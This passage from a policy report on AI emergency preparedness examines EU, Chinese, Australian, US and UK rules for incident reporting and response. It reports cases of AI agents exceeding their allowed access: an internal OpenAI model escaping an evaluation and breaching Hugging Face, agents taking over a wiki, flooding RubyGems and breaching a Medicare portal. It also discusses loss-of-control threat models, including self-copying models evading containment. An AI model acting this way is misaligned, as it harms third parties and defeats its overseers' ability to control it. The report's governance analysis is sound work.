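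Guidance was due in August 2025. The Commission released a draft that September with definitions, examples and a reporting template (European Commission, 2025). It doesn't appear to have published a final version. The draft doesn't cover the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers have a separate duty to report to the AI Office.

### How little of this is a contingency plan

The AI Act requires very little of what the worked plan for the invented agent contained. The ranking program must have a stop button, but the supermarket chain doesn't have to decide in advance who will press it or what level of bias would justify pressing it. Nobody has to plan for the 1,000 applications that still need reading once the program is off, even though the chain may have let most of its recruiters go by then.

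The closest provision is the fundamental rights assessment, which must include a short contingency plan, written before use, that describes the measures to take if the risks materialize, including internal governance and a way to complain. But this requirement applies to the hospital and not the supermarket chain, and the user who writes the plan may know little about how the program fails.

Providers must respond to problems, but the rules mostly don't require them to plan how. If the Dutch company finds that its program doesn't comply, it must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. After reporting a serious incident, it must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It can't alter the program in a way that might obscure the cause until it has told the authorities. This protects the evidence, but it also means that engineers shouldn't rush out a fix. Switching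 the program off is safer and less likely to obscure the cause, which is a good reason to have a fallback ready.

The Act mentions "backup or fail-safe plans" only as one way to make a system robust. It does require a "post-market monitoring plan", but this mainly concerns how the provider collects information about the system's performance after sale. The omnibus dropped the compulsory template for this plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027.

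The Act generally does not regulate research and laboratory testing before a system is sold, but it does regulate tests in real-world conditions. If the Dutch company tried its program on real applicants, it would have to report serious incidents during the trial, fix the problem or suspend the test, and have a procedure for promptly recalling the program if the test ended. The Act therefore requires some emergency preparation before release, but only when people outside the company are already exposed to the system.

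### The delay

The duties for listed uses were originally due to apply on August 2, 2026. The omnibus, signed on July 8, took effect on July 27, six days before that deadline. Under the European Union's new timetable:

- the main duties for listed uses, including recruitment, apply from December 2, 2027;
- those for AI in regulated products apply from August 2, 2028;
- providers and users of older systems intended for public authorities have until August 2, 2030, to comply.

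The omnibus postponed Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, but didn't change the starting date for incident reporting, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives as August 2, 2026. Until Article 6 applies, no system legally counts as high-risk, so in practice the reporting duty almost certainly has to wait too. The same reasoning applies to conformity assessment and the database.

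Other systems already on the market are exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly. One sale is enough to qualify, so if the Dutch company sells its program to one employer on December 1, 2027, it can sell the same design to a thousand more the following year without complying. Software companies update their products often, so many will eventually lose the exemption, but the rule gives them a reason to delay a major redesign, even one that would make the program fairer.

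The official reason for the delay is that companies lacked the standards, guidance and national authorities they needed. A provider that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

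In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had called for a two-year pause, arguing that unclear and overlapping rules were making Europe less competitive. Some critics think a delay doesn't go far enough. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus delayed the rules without fixing this.

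Civil society groups objected for the opposite reason. In November 2025, more than 100 of them, along with trade unions, signed an open letter calling the wider omnibus plans a historic rollback of digital rights. They thought the delay left people exposed to systems the EU had already judged risky, and they opposed letting companies exempt themselves without a public record. They had some success on the second point, since the registration requirement survived. A year later, civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

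The missing standards are a good reason to postpone only the duties that depend on them. A small company can't easily show that its program is accurate enough when nobody has agreed how to measure accuracy. But the supermarket chain doesn't need a European standard to tell applicants that software is ranking them, or to stop using a program it knows is discriminating. The EU could have started those duties in August 2026, along with a simple form of incident reporting, and the early reports would have helped the people still writing the standards.

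## The EU Code of Practice for the most capable models

The EU kept the original schedule for its rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of work and are often built into other companies' products. The rules took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. They apply to whoever develops the model, so the Dutch company would have to follow them only if it had trained the model its ranking program uses.

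The AI Act describes most of these duties in a sentence or two. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns them into procedures. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only the most capable models and requires a developer to explain to the AI Office why each one is safe enough to release.

### The duties in the AI Act

Article 53 of the Act applies to nearly every general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, tell businesses that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Compliance has been uneven. On the day enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that OpenAI had published a summary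 for its model GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

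The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A Claude model that falls just short of California's definition would still come under the EU rules. A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model trained with fewer operations if it is among the most advanced.

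Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that a model will pass it. For a model intended for the EU market, the deadline can fall months before release, while training is still under way.

### Who signed and what signing means

Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act but must show another way that it meets them. Following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to the Code's own text.

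The Commission lists 21 full signatories to the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, as Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* notes. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

During the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. It can now demand documents, commission independent tests of a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with €20 billion in revenue could therefore be fined up to €600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. Models on the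 market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission confirmed its first use of these powers on August 29, 2026. It had sent requests for information about systemic risks to more than 30 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026).

### Deciding whether to go ahead

The text of the chapter is available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Each signatory must write a safety framework that covers at least four risks:

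- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

For each of these risks, the company defines tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier its model has not reached. It then describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far.

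Suppose the invented company sets three tiers for cyberattacks. A tier 1 agent can exploit well-known flaws in old software, a tier 2 agent can break into a poorly defended company network on its own, and a tier 3 agent can do the same to a bank. The current agent is at tier 1, and the company expects its successor to reach tier 2 in about nine months, so it has that long to build the tier 2 safeguards. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that such forecasts would also let governments prepare.

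The company must include a safety margin, because tests can understate what a model can do. Suppose its framework places an agent in tier 2 if the agent completes at least 20% of a set of hacking tasks. An agent that completes 18% is too close to that threshold for the company to assume it belongs in tier 1.

Signatories may continue to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and hold the model back, restrict it or recall it as necessary. This applies even if their competitors carry on. Anthropic signed the Code, so it is still committed to something like the general pause it dropped from its own policy in February 2026.

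However, the company decides what level of risk is acceptable, and one eager to release a model can write lenient criteria. The main check before release is that independent evaluators must usually test the model too. Under the Code, they should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. A company can skip independent testing if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a great deal while there are so few qualified evaluators.

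Much less of the chapter is about emergencies. A signatory has to name the executives responsible for responding to serious incidents and maintain a security team that can handle breaches. Like California's law, the Code leaves out the details of a contingency plan, such as who can order a shutdown. Zhang and colleagues, who study safety frameworks as a form of emergency preparation, say they are more interested in fire-resistant buildings than in fire escapes, and the Code similarly covers prevention more than emergency response.

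### The Model Report

The Model Report sets out the company's case for releasing a particular model. It must explain why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable. These conditions could be the start of a contingency plan, because staff can watch for them as warning signs. If the invented company's case depends on its monitor catching every strange login, the company should reconsider whether the agent is safe to sell if the monitor misses one.

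The report also covers how the company has used the model, including to build other models, and how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. It must include all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's work from each test. Officials can use these examples to look for problems that an average score might hide, such as an agent that passed a test by cheating.

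Suppose the invented company's engineers realize on March 1, 2027, that a training run will pass 10^25 operations for the first time. The company has until March 15 to notify the Commission. If it takes the full two weeks, it must approve its framework by April 12 and give the AI Office the full text within five business days. It plans to release the model on June 1. The Model Report is due by then, but the company can take another 15 business days, until June 22, if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. The interim report gives the reasons for going ahead but can leave out most of the test results.

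The AI Office may therefore receive the evidence three weeks after customers get the model, and even an on-time report can arrive on release day. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the report as due before release, but companies only have to write it by then, not submit it. The AI Office can order a company to withdraw a model after release, but it is not guaranteed time to object beforehand.

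After release, the company must update the report if something seriously weakens its case, such as a serious incident, a near miss or a new tool that makes the model more capable. If the cause is a deliberate change by the company, it must finish the update before the changed version goes on sale. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

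| Document | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The full text, within five business days of approval | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model Report | The full text, apart from anything national security law protects | A summary of the results and safeguards, on the same condition |
| Detailed records of the model's design, tests and safeguards | On request | Nothing |
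| Serious incident reports | An initial report, regular updates and a final report | Nothing |

Companies have a lot of discretion over public summaries because they can argue that publication isn't necessary and can remove sensitive commercial information. California's officials receive much less information than the EU's, but the state requires large developers to publish their frameworks. Europeans may therefore learn more about some companies' plans from documents published under California's law than from those published under EU rules.

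### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The Code defines "without undue delay" through specific deadlines, which run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must report even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm.

| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
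| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The initial report covers what happened, who suffered harm and what the company is doing about it. If the incident continues, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. It submits a final report with the root cause within 60 days of resolving the incident. Healey recommends this two-step approach. Under the Code, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should ease some of the company's legal concerns about reporting.

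The five-day category is the main difference from the deadlines for high-risk systems, but its legal basis is uncertain. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) explain the problem in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. The Act's definition of a serious incident predates its rules for general-purpose models. The definition covers serious harm to property, which appears to mean physical objects, so a break-in that damages only data might not count. The Commission's guidelines and the Code both add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a court. A company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, can more easily argue that it doesn't have to report a break-in.

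It is also unclear which breaches count as "serious." If the invented company's agent logs in to a supplier's system on Sunday and downloads the customer list, and staff notice the same day, the Code could require a report by Friday, while California wouldn't require one. But the company might argue that one agent downloading one customer list isn't a serious breach. Bastians and Herbosch suggest considering whether the model got around controls meant to isolate it and how many agents took part.

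OpenAI's reports in 2026 don't show a clear threshold for which incidents it reports. It reported the Hugging Face breach and an episode in which its agents took over a German wiki. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the wiki episode was serious enough to require a report. But OpenAI filed no formal report after its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of software packages, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

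The Code does not require a separate report on a near miss. If the login had failed because the supplier's password had expired, the company might still have had to revise its Model Report. It would also have to tell the AI Office about any pattern of failed logins that it could reasonably connect to a later serious incident. Bastians and Herbosch would require a report whenever a near miss shows that a model has become substantially more dangerous.

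### How the Code was written

The Commission appointed independent experts in the autumn of 2024 to lead the drafting in four working groups. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists the chairs of the three groups responsible for the safety chapter: Matthias Samwald, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. About a thousand participants from companies, universities, governments and civil society could comment.

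The chairs published drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025. Participants commented in writing and had less than three weeks, until March 30, to respond to the third draft. The final version came out on July 10, about two months after the date set in the Act.

Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. In April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this gave the industry privileged access. The Commission's reason was that these companies would have to follow the Code. That justifies asking them whether a test is practical, but it is a weaker reason for discussing separately with them how strict the rules should be.

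The first draft's list of compulsory risks included large-scale discrimination. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that companies could consider, a change that civil society groups opposed. The final chapter also leaves discrimination off the compulsory list, but it says companies "will draw upon" a set of examples that includes non-discrimination when they look for other systemic risks. Companies therefore have to consider discrimination, but they can conclude that their model poses no systemic risk of this kind.

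The chairs also dropped numerical performance indicators. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has stricter reporting commitments instead, and states that indicators should not be expected in the final version. One indicator might have been the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. Officials can check such a number quickly, but a company can train its model to score well on it. Without indicators, someone at the AI Office has to read the company's argument and judge whether it is sound.

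The office may not have enough people to do this. In a statement published with the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, with much higher pay for technical experts. They also asked for a dedicated channel for whistleblowers.

Companies had the opposite complaint. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. This objection has some basis, since Article 55 doesn't mention independent evaluators or a five-day deadline. But the Code is optional, and Meta still has to satisfy Article 55 without it. The chairs responded to concerns about overreach by saying they had written the chapter for only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better test.

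### Models that stay inside the company

In August 2026, OpenAI blamed most of the Hugging Face breach on an internal model it did not intend to release. In *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported that the EU's rules might not apply to that model.

The Act's own text supports the case against coverage. Article 2 applies the Act to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and the definition of such a model excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. The Act's exemption for laboratory testing may also apply, but MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure what happens when a model escapes from a closed test and attacks real systems. Lawmakers probably wrote the exemption for planned trials rather than accidents.

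The case for covering internal models relies largely on Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties of their own. This one says the duties shouldn't apply to a company's own model if its use is purely internal, isn't essential to a product or service for others, and doesn't affect people's rights. The Commission takes this to mean that the duties do apply when the internal use is essential to such a product or service, or affects the rights of people in the EU. Under its guidelines, such a model counts as placed on the market.

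*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues more broadly from the same recital that a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Under the Act, putting a system into service can include the developer's "own use in the Union". Companies nearly always give an internal model tools and access to their files, so most internal models that do real work would count as being on the market. Pistillo would exclude systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research.

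This reading is reasonable but has two weak points. A company could say that using a model only to help build its successor is research. It might also keep the model out of its EU offices, so that only engineers in San Francisco use it. Pistillo suggests that the rules for AI systems could still apply if staff in the EU use the system's output.

The Code can't cover a model that the Act leaves out, because the Act's definitions take priority over the Code's. This limit applies even though the Code refers to the "entire model lifecycle" and defines "use" to include use by the company itself. The deadline for a Model Report also depends on a release date, which an internal model may never have.

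The answer therefore depends on what the company does with the model:

| The invented company's model | Do the EU rules apply? |
|---|---|
| It goes on sale in the EU in June, and engineers are testing it in March | Probably, though the AI Office may have to wait until June to enforce them |
| It never goes on sale, but it runs the customer service that EU buyers depend on | Probably, on the Commission's reading |
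| It never goes on sale, and staff in the EU use it for office work | Arguably, on Pistillo's reading |
| It never goes on sale, and engineers use it only in tests and experiments | Probably not |

The first answer fits the Commission's view that a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run, as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

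OpenAI's internal model appears to belong in the last row, at least for the evaluation in which it escaped. It could belong in the second row if OpenAI also relied on it to run its products, but its role in the breach doesn't establish that. Bastians and Herbosch think the breach was reportable because it also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9 while the incident was under way. They think OpenAI then had to include the internal model in its report, because leaving out the main attacker would have made the report almost useless.

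The doubt raised in August was therefore justified. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a good argument that it had no obligation to the AI Office. California's law, by contrast, explicitly mentions internal use, but the breach didn't qualify under it either.

Bastians and Herbosch suggest requiring reports on models used only internally whenever a substantial effect in the EU is foreseeable, but they aren't sure that the current Act allows this. They also propose a safe harbor that would protect companies from penalties for incidents they report. The first idea addresses this problem better, because a company that believes the Act doesn't cover its model has little reason to want protection from its penalties.

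## China's national emergency plan and government planning elsewhere

The rules described so far mostly apply to companies, but a company can act only on what it controls. Suppose copies of the invented company's agent are disrupting hospital booking systems from servers that somebody has rented from cloud providers in three countries. The company can shut down its own servers and phone the cloud providers, but it can't order them to do anything. It also can't send patients to other hospitals, put a warning on every phone in the country, or ask a foreign government to disconnect a data center.

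A government's plan has to settle who can declare an emergency, which agency takes charge, whom officials can give orders to and under what law, who informs the public, and who contacts other governments. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that officials can work on these questions without knowing how likely any particular disaster is. For example, a ministry can check now whether anyone would notice if an unreleased model copied itself to rented servers, which agency would take charge, and whether officials have the legal power to make the cloud provider switch the servers off.

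### China's plan

The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025. The announcement also repealed the 2005 decision that had put the previous plan into effect.

China's new national emergency plan, as printed by Zhengzhou Daily (2025), divides emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to public order, and doesn't name AI in any of the four. It mentions AI security once, at the end of a long list of things that officials should monitor, which also includes earthquakes, infectious diseases and unusual movements in financial markets. The plan doesn't define an AI emergency or say who would lead the response to one. Commentators often make a stronger claim than this text supports, that the plan lists AI security among potential national disasters. Open Forum's *Australia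 needs an AI crisis plan* puts it that way, and Zhang and colleagues take the wording as a sign that Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks.

Chinese officials would probably fit an AI incident into an existing class of emergency. The accident class includes cybersecurity and data security incidents, and the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, coordinates the response to them. The incident with the agent in the hospital systems would probably fall into this class. If the agent had instead helped somebody release a pathogen, the National Health Commission would handle the outbreak.

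The plan is much more specific about what the authorities can do once an emergency has begun.

| Task | What China's plan provides |
|---|---|
| Declare an emergency | Four levels of warning and four of response; whoever starts a response also ends it |
| Coordinate agencies | The central leadership can set up a national command with Party, government, military and local officials |
| Order others to act | Officials can close areas, stop work, production and transport, and requisition property |
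| Inform the public | Brief facts promptly, and normally a press conference within 24 hours |
| Speak to other states | Exchanges and cooperation between emergency teams, but no procedure for warning another government |

Some of these provisions would suit an AI emergency well. Under the plan, officials are to raise the response level decisively for extreme events that are unlikely but very dangerous. An organization involved in an emergency must report it truthfully, and local officials must immediately pass on anything that might become a major emergency, even if it doesn't yet meet the official grading criteria. By contrast, California's SB 53 mostly requires reports only after somebody has been hurt. The plan also provides for gongs, whistles and knocks on the door to warn people whom electronic warnings don't reach, which would help if an incident took down the phone network.

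Other provisions fit less well. The power to requisition property concerns emergency supplies, which may not include a cloud company's servers. Local governments normally lead the response, but software has no obvious location. If the agent were running in three provinces, the provinces could respond jointly or the central government could take over, and deciding which might take up the first few hours. Under the plan, officials are also supposed to guide public opinion, not just publish facts, so the public would depend heavily on the government's own account.

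### Guidelines for AI services

TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, gives more detailed advice in its emergency guidelines for generative AI services. It adopted them on September 15, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. The guidelines don't bind companies.

The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories, including harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that severity depends partly on the importance of the affected service and data and on the size of business losses. The guidelines have four severity levels, which the December 2024 draft called particularly severe, severe, moderate and general, according to Digital Policy Alert. When a company detects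 an incident, its response team assesses it, activates the relevant plan and starts limiting the damage.

The guidelines also adopt the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law (revised in 2024): prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues suggest what developers and others could do in each phase.

| Phase | What the developer can do | What others can do |
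|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, with precautions for each | Governments open channels for urgent reports; researchers develop standard tests |
| Monitoring and early warning | Test models regularly and watch for suspicious requests | Cloud companies look for models that are copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Restrict or suspend the model, including for its own staff | Cloud companies cut off hardware; vetted outside experts help with repairs |
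| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate without seeking to blame staff, then revise its safety framework | Officials and cloud companies join exercises based on past incidents and near misses |

Safety frameworks help mainly with the first two phases. If the hypothetical agent's score on hacking tasks rises from 8% to 18% between January and March, and the company tells the government, officials have some time to get hospitals to fix their weakest systems before the agent improves further.

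Zhang and colleagues compare this kind of testing to the China Earthquake Administration's monitoring of seismic activity. The comparison is useful, but it leaves out that the earthquake agency runs its own sensors and loses nothing by raising the alarm, while an AI developer tests its own product and may have to delay a release if the results are bad. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that self-governance can lead to underreporting, and that frameworks work best for dangers somebody has already thought to measure.

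### What China requires before release

China already has an official check on AI before release. American lawmakers are still debating one, and California requires only a published report at release. Under rules China issued in 2023, a company must register its model and pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people.

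The Chinese assessment, however, mostly concerns other dangers. The national standard for generative AI services lists 31 risks, covering content, discrimination, fair commerce, individual rights and reliability. Companies also need records of their training data and a sound plan for monitoring the service. According to Zhang and colleagues, China doesn't yet require developers to test whether a model could help make a biological weapon, carry out a serious cyberattack or escape human control. It doesn't require a safety framework with capability thresholds either. A February 2024 draft of the standard directed companies to pay close attention to models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons.

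Voluntary commitments fill part of this gap. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, promised to assess the safety of models before release and keep testing them afterwards. But a survey by the consultancy Concordia AI, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations.

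Under Zhang and colleagues' proposal, companies would need a safety framework and tests for catastrophic risks to register. This would be a fairly small change to a system companies already use. But registration applies to public services, so the new requirements might not cover a model kept inside the company, even if it is the company's most capable model.

A government can tell many users to stop running an AI system even when its developer cannot recall it, as with an open-source program already on people's machines. In early 2026, the open-source AI agent OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. China's computer emergency response team warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Regulators then moved to restrict its use in state-owned companies and government agencies.

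### When nobody controls the system

The hardest case for a government is when a developer has lost control of its model. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organization RAND, defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with potentially catastrophic results. It analyzes such an emergency in three stages: detection, escalation and containment.

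The study finds that governments could easily miss the start of a loss of control. Experts don't agree on which capabilities could lead to one or which warning signs matter most. Most of the evidence comes from developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. The study recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that governments keep better track of large computing resources.

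Escalation is probably the easiest stage to improve. RAND found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. If the invented company told a ministry on Sunday morning that it could no longer stop 40 copies of its agent, officials might spend the day deciding whether this was an emergency. RAND recommends that developers write and rehearse escalation procedures, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect whistleblowers. California has since adopted versions of both government measures. Its law sets a deadline for the company's report but doesn't specify which reports should start an emergency response.

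Ordinary security tools such as firewalls are still essential for containment, but they may not be enough. Containment may also fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Developers should therefore prepare measures that they can use quickly and adapt as the situation changes.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) concentrates on what happens after an incident is detected. Its framework covers only catastrophic cases and divides them by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The first kind needs a response plan, but a plan can't help with the second, so governments have to invest beforehand in making it less likely, for example by keeping physical controls over power systems in human hands.

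Gruetzemacher further divides the costly cases by cause. In an accidental case, such as many trading agents reacting to each other faster than people can follow, the best response is a circuit breaker installed in advance, like those that already halt trading automatically on stock exchanges. If a system is deliberately resisting control, officials need a series of increasingly severe measures and prior agreement on who can authorize each one. They also have to deal with the underlying threat before lifting the restrictions.

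The distinction between costly and impossible cases helps with budgeting but is less useful in an emergency, when officials may not know which kind they face. The framework also doesn't cover detection and verification, where RAND found some of the most basic gaps. Its most practical suggestion is to reduce the side effects of a response. A minister will hesitate to disconnect a network if nobody knows whether hospitals and food suppliers can manage without it. Backup arrangements make a shutdown less harmful, so someone is more likely to order it in time. The same reasoning applies to the customer fallbacks in a company's plan.

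### Australia's cyber arrangements

Australia's National AI Plan, published in December 2025, commits the government to handling AI incidents within its existing crisis management framework. Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors argue in an Open Forum article that this isn't enough. The framework has no category for AI, so they expect officials to fall back on the plan for cyber incidents, under which the cybersecurity minister leads and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates.

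The cyber plan covers events that affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems. If a chatbot coaches somebody through making a biological weapon, nobody has broken into anything and every computer is working normally, so the plan could bring in network specialists when the government needs biologists and the chatbot's developer. Grundy and Sadler propose making AI a separate category, with a plan that identifies the companies, data center operators and experts to call and settles who can authorize what. It would also set up lines of communication with foreign governments, especially the United States, since many of the companies and computers involved would be abroad.

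Grundy and Sadler report that the government says it is already preparing for any potential AI-related incident and evaluating how AI harms fit the existing framework. There is a reasonable case for this approach, since officials who have worked through floods and data breaches together know each other, and a separate plan can cause disputes about which plan applies. In the first hours of an incident, nobody may know whether an attacker, a faulty update or an AI agent caused it. Some AI incidents also fit the cyber definition well, including an OpenAI agent's June 2026 breach of an Australian Medicare data portal, which Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

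Mengesha and colleagues provide some evidence on how much existing arrangements can handle. They wrote scenarios for four threats: AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, loss of control, and the use of AI to seize power. For each threat, they varied three features, such as whether the harm was intended, giving eight combinations. They then rated government capabilities on whether they would be needed, whether the government could use them in time, and how well they would work.

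Governments could partly rely on existing institutions in the biological and cyber scenarios, but much less in those involving loss of control or seizures of power. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated had no substitute, so lacking any one of them could cause the whole response to fail. These results support the Australian government's position on biological and cyber threats, but its critics' position on loss of control and seizures of power. The evidence is thin, since the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list, none more than twice, and it considers the results tentative.

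A sensible compromise would be to keep the single framework and add an AI annex with its own contact list and a named lead for incidents that don't involve an attack. This is close to what Grundy and Sadler ask for.

### The United States and Britain

In the United States, the main weakness has been deciding who is in charge. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) assessed how prepared the federal government was for three scenarios: a model that escapes control, the theft of a powerful model's weights, and users who get around a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. It noted that the National Preparedness Report didn't mention AI risk. Its ten recommendations included a hotline staffed by people trained to recognize an AI emergency, a dedicated response unit, regular drills, and inspectors inside AI companies.

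The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 addressed some of these issues. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report by the think tank Center for a New American Security, called the plan an ambitious foundation that left open questions about implementation and legal authority. The report recommended that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation lead the federal government's work on AI risks, with enough money to do so. It also recommended that AI companies help update the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's incident response playbooks, that agencies hold regular exercises with companies, and that officials prepare policies for particular scenarios in advance.

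CNAS argues that even an administration that dislikes regulation has a practical reason to prepare for AI disasters. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set nuclear power back by decades, and a badly handled AI disaster could do the same to AI. If the government has practiced its response, a smaller incident is less likely to cause a panic.

The federal guides of May and October 2026 have since added advice on AI agents, but they are voluntary and can't give an agency power over a company that refuses to cooperate. The FRONTIER Act would give agencies that power, but it was still a bill in the autumn. If the hospital emergency happened now, federal officials would have good technical advice but no law written for the purpose.

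Britain uses its National Security Risk Assessment to choose which risks to prepare for. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. Nobody can estimate the chance of losing control of an AI system that precisely, so the assessment can exclude this risk before anyone has asked whether the country could cope with it.

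Even a correct forecast may not help much. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the government didn't prepare for a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Britain now also tests what its government can do in an emergency, whatever the cause, and in 2026 it assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues would extend that approach to AI. In their pilot, mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. When they counted only measures that would stop a crisis outright, containing a deployed system ranked first and mobilizing institutions fell almost to the bottom. A government needs both capabilities, because coordinating institutions can't end the emergency unless someone involved can have the system switched off.

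### How 24 countries compare

The broadest comparison so far is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026. Its writing group, based at Chinese institutions, used public information up to the end of August to assess 24 countries, including China, the United States, Britain and Australia. The group graded each country on 22 aspects of readiness, using a five-grade scale on which the top two grades indicate "relatively stable arrangements".

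For emergency response, a country reaches the second-highest grade if it meets three conditions:

- it has an emergency plan or procedure that covers AI;
- it has formal coordination between agencies, a review of a past incident, or a record of restoring a system;
- it has held an exercise with an AI scenario or handled a real AI incident since 2024.

| Capacity | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
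|---|---|
| Monitoring AI risks | About two-thirds |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | About 40% |
| Cross-border warnings, shared cases and joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | About a quarter |

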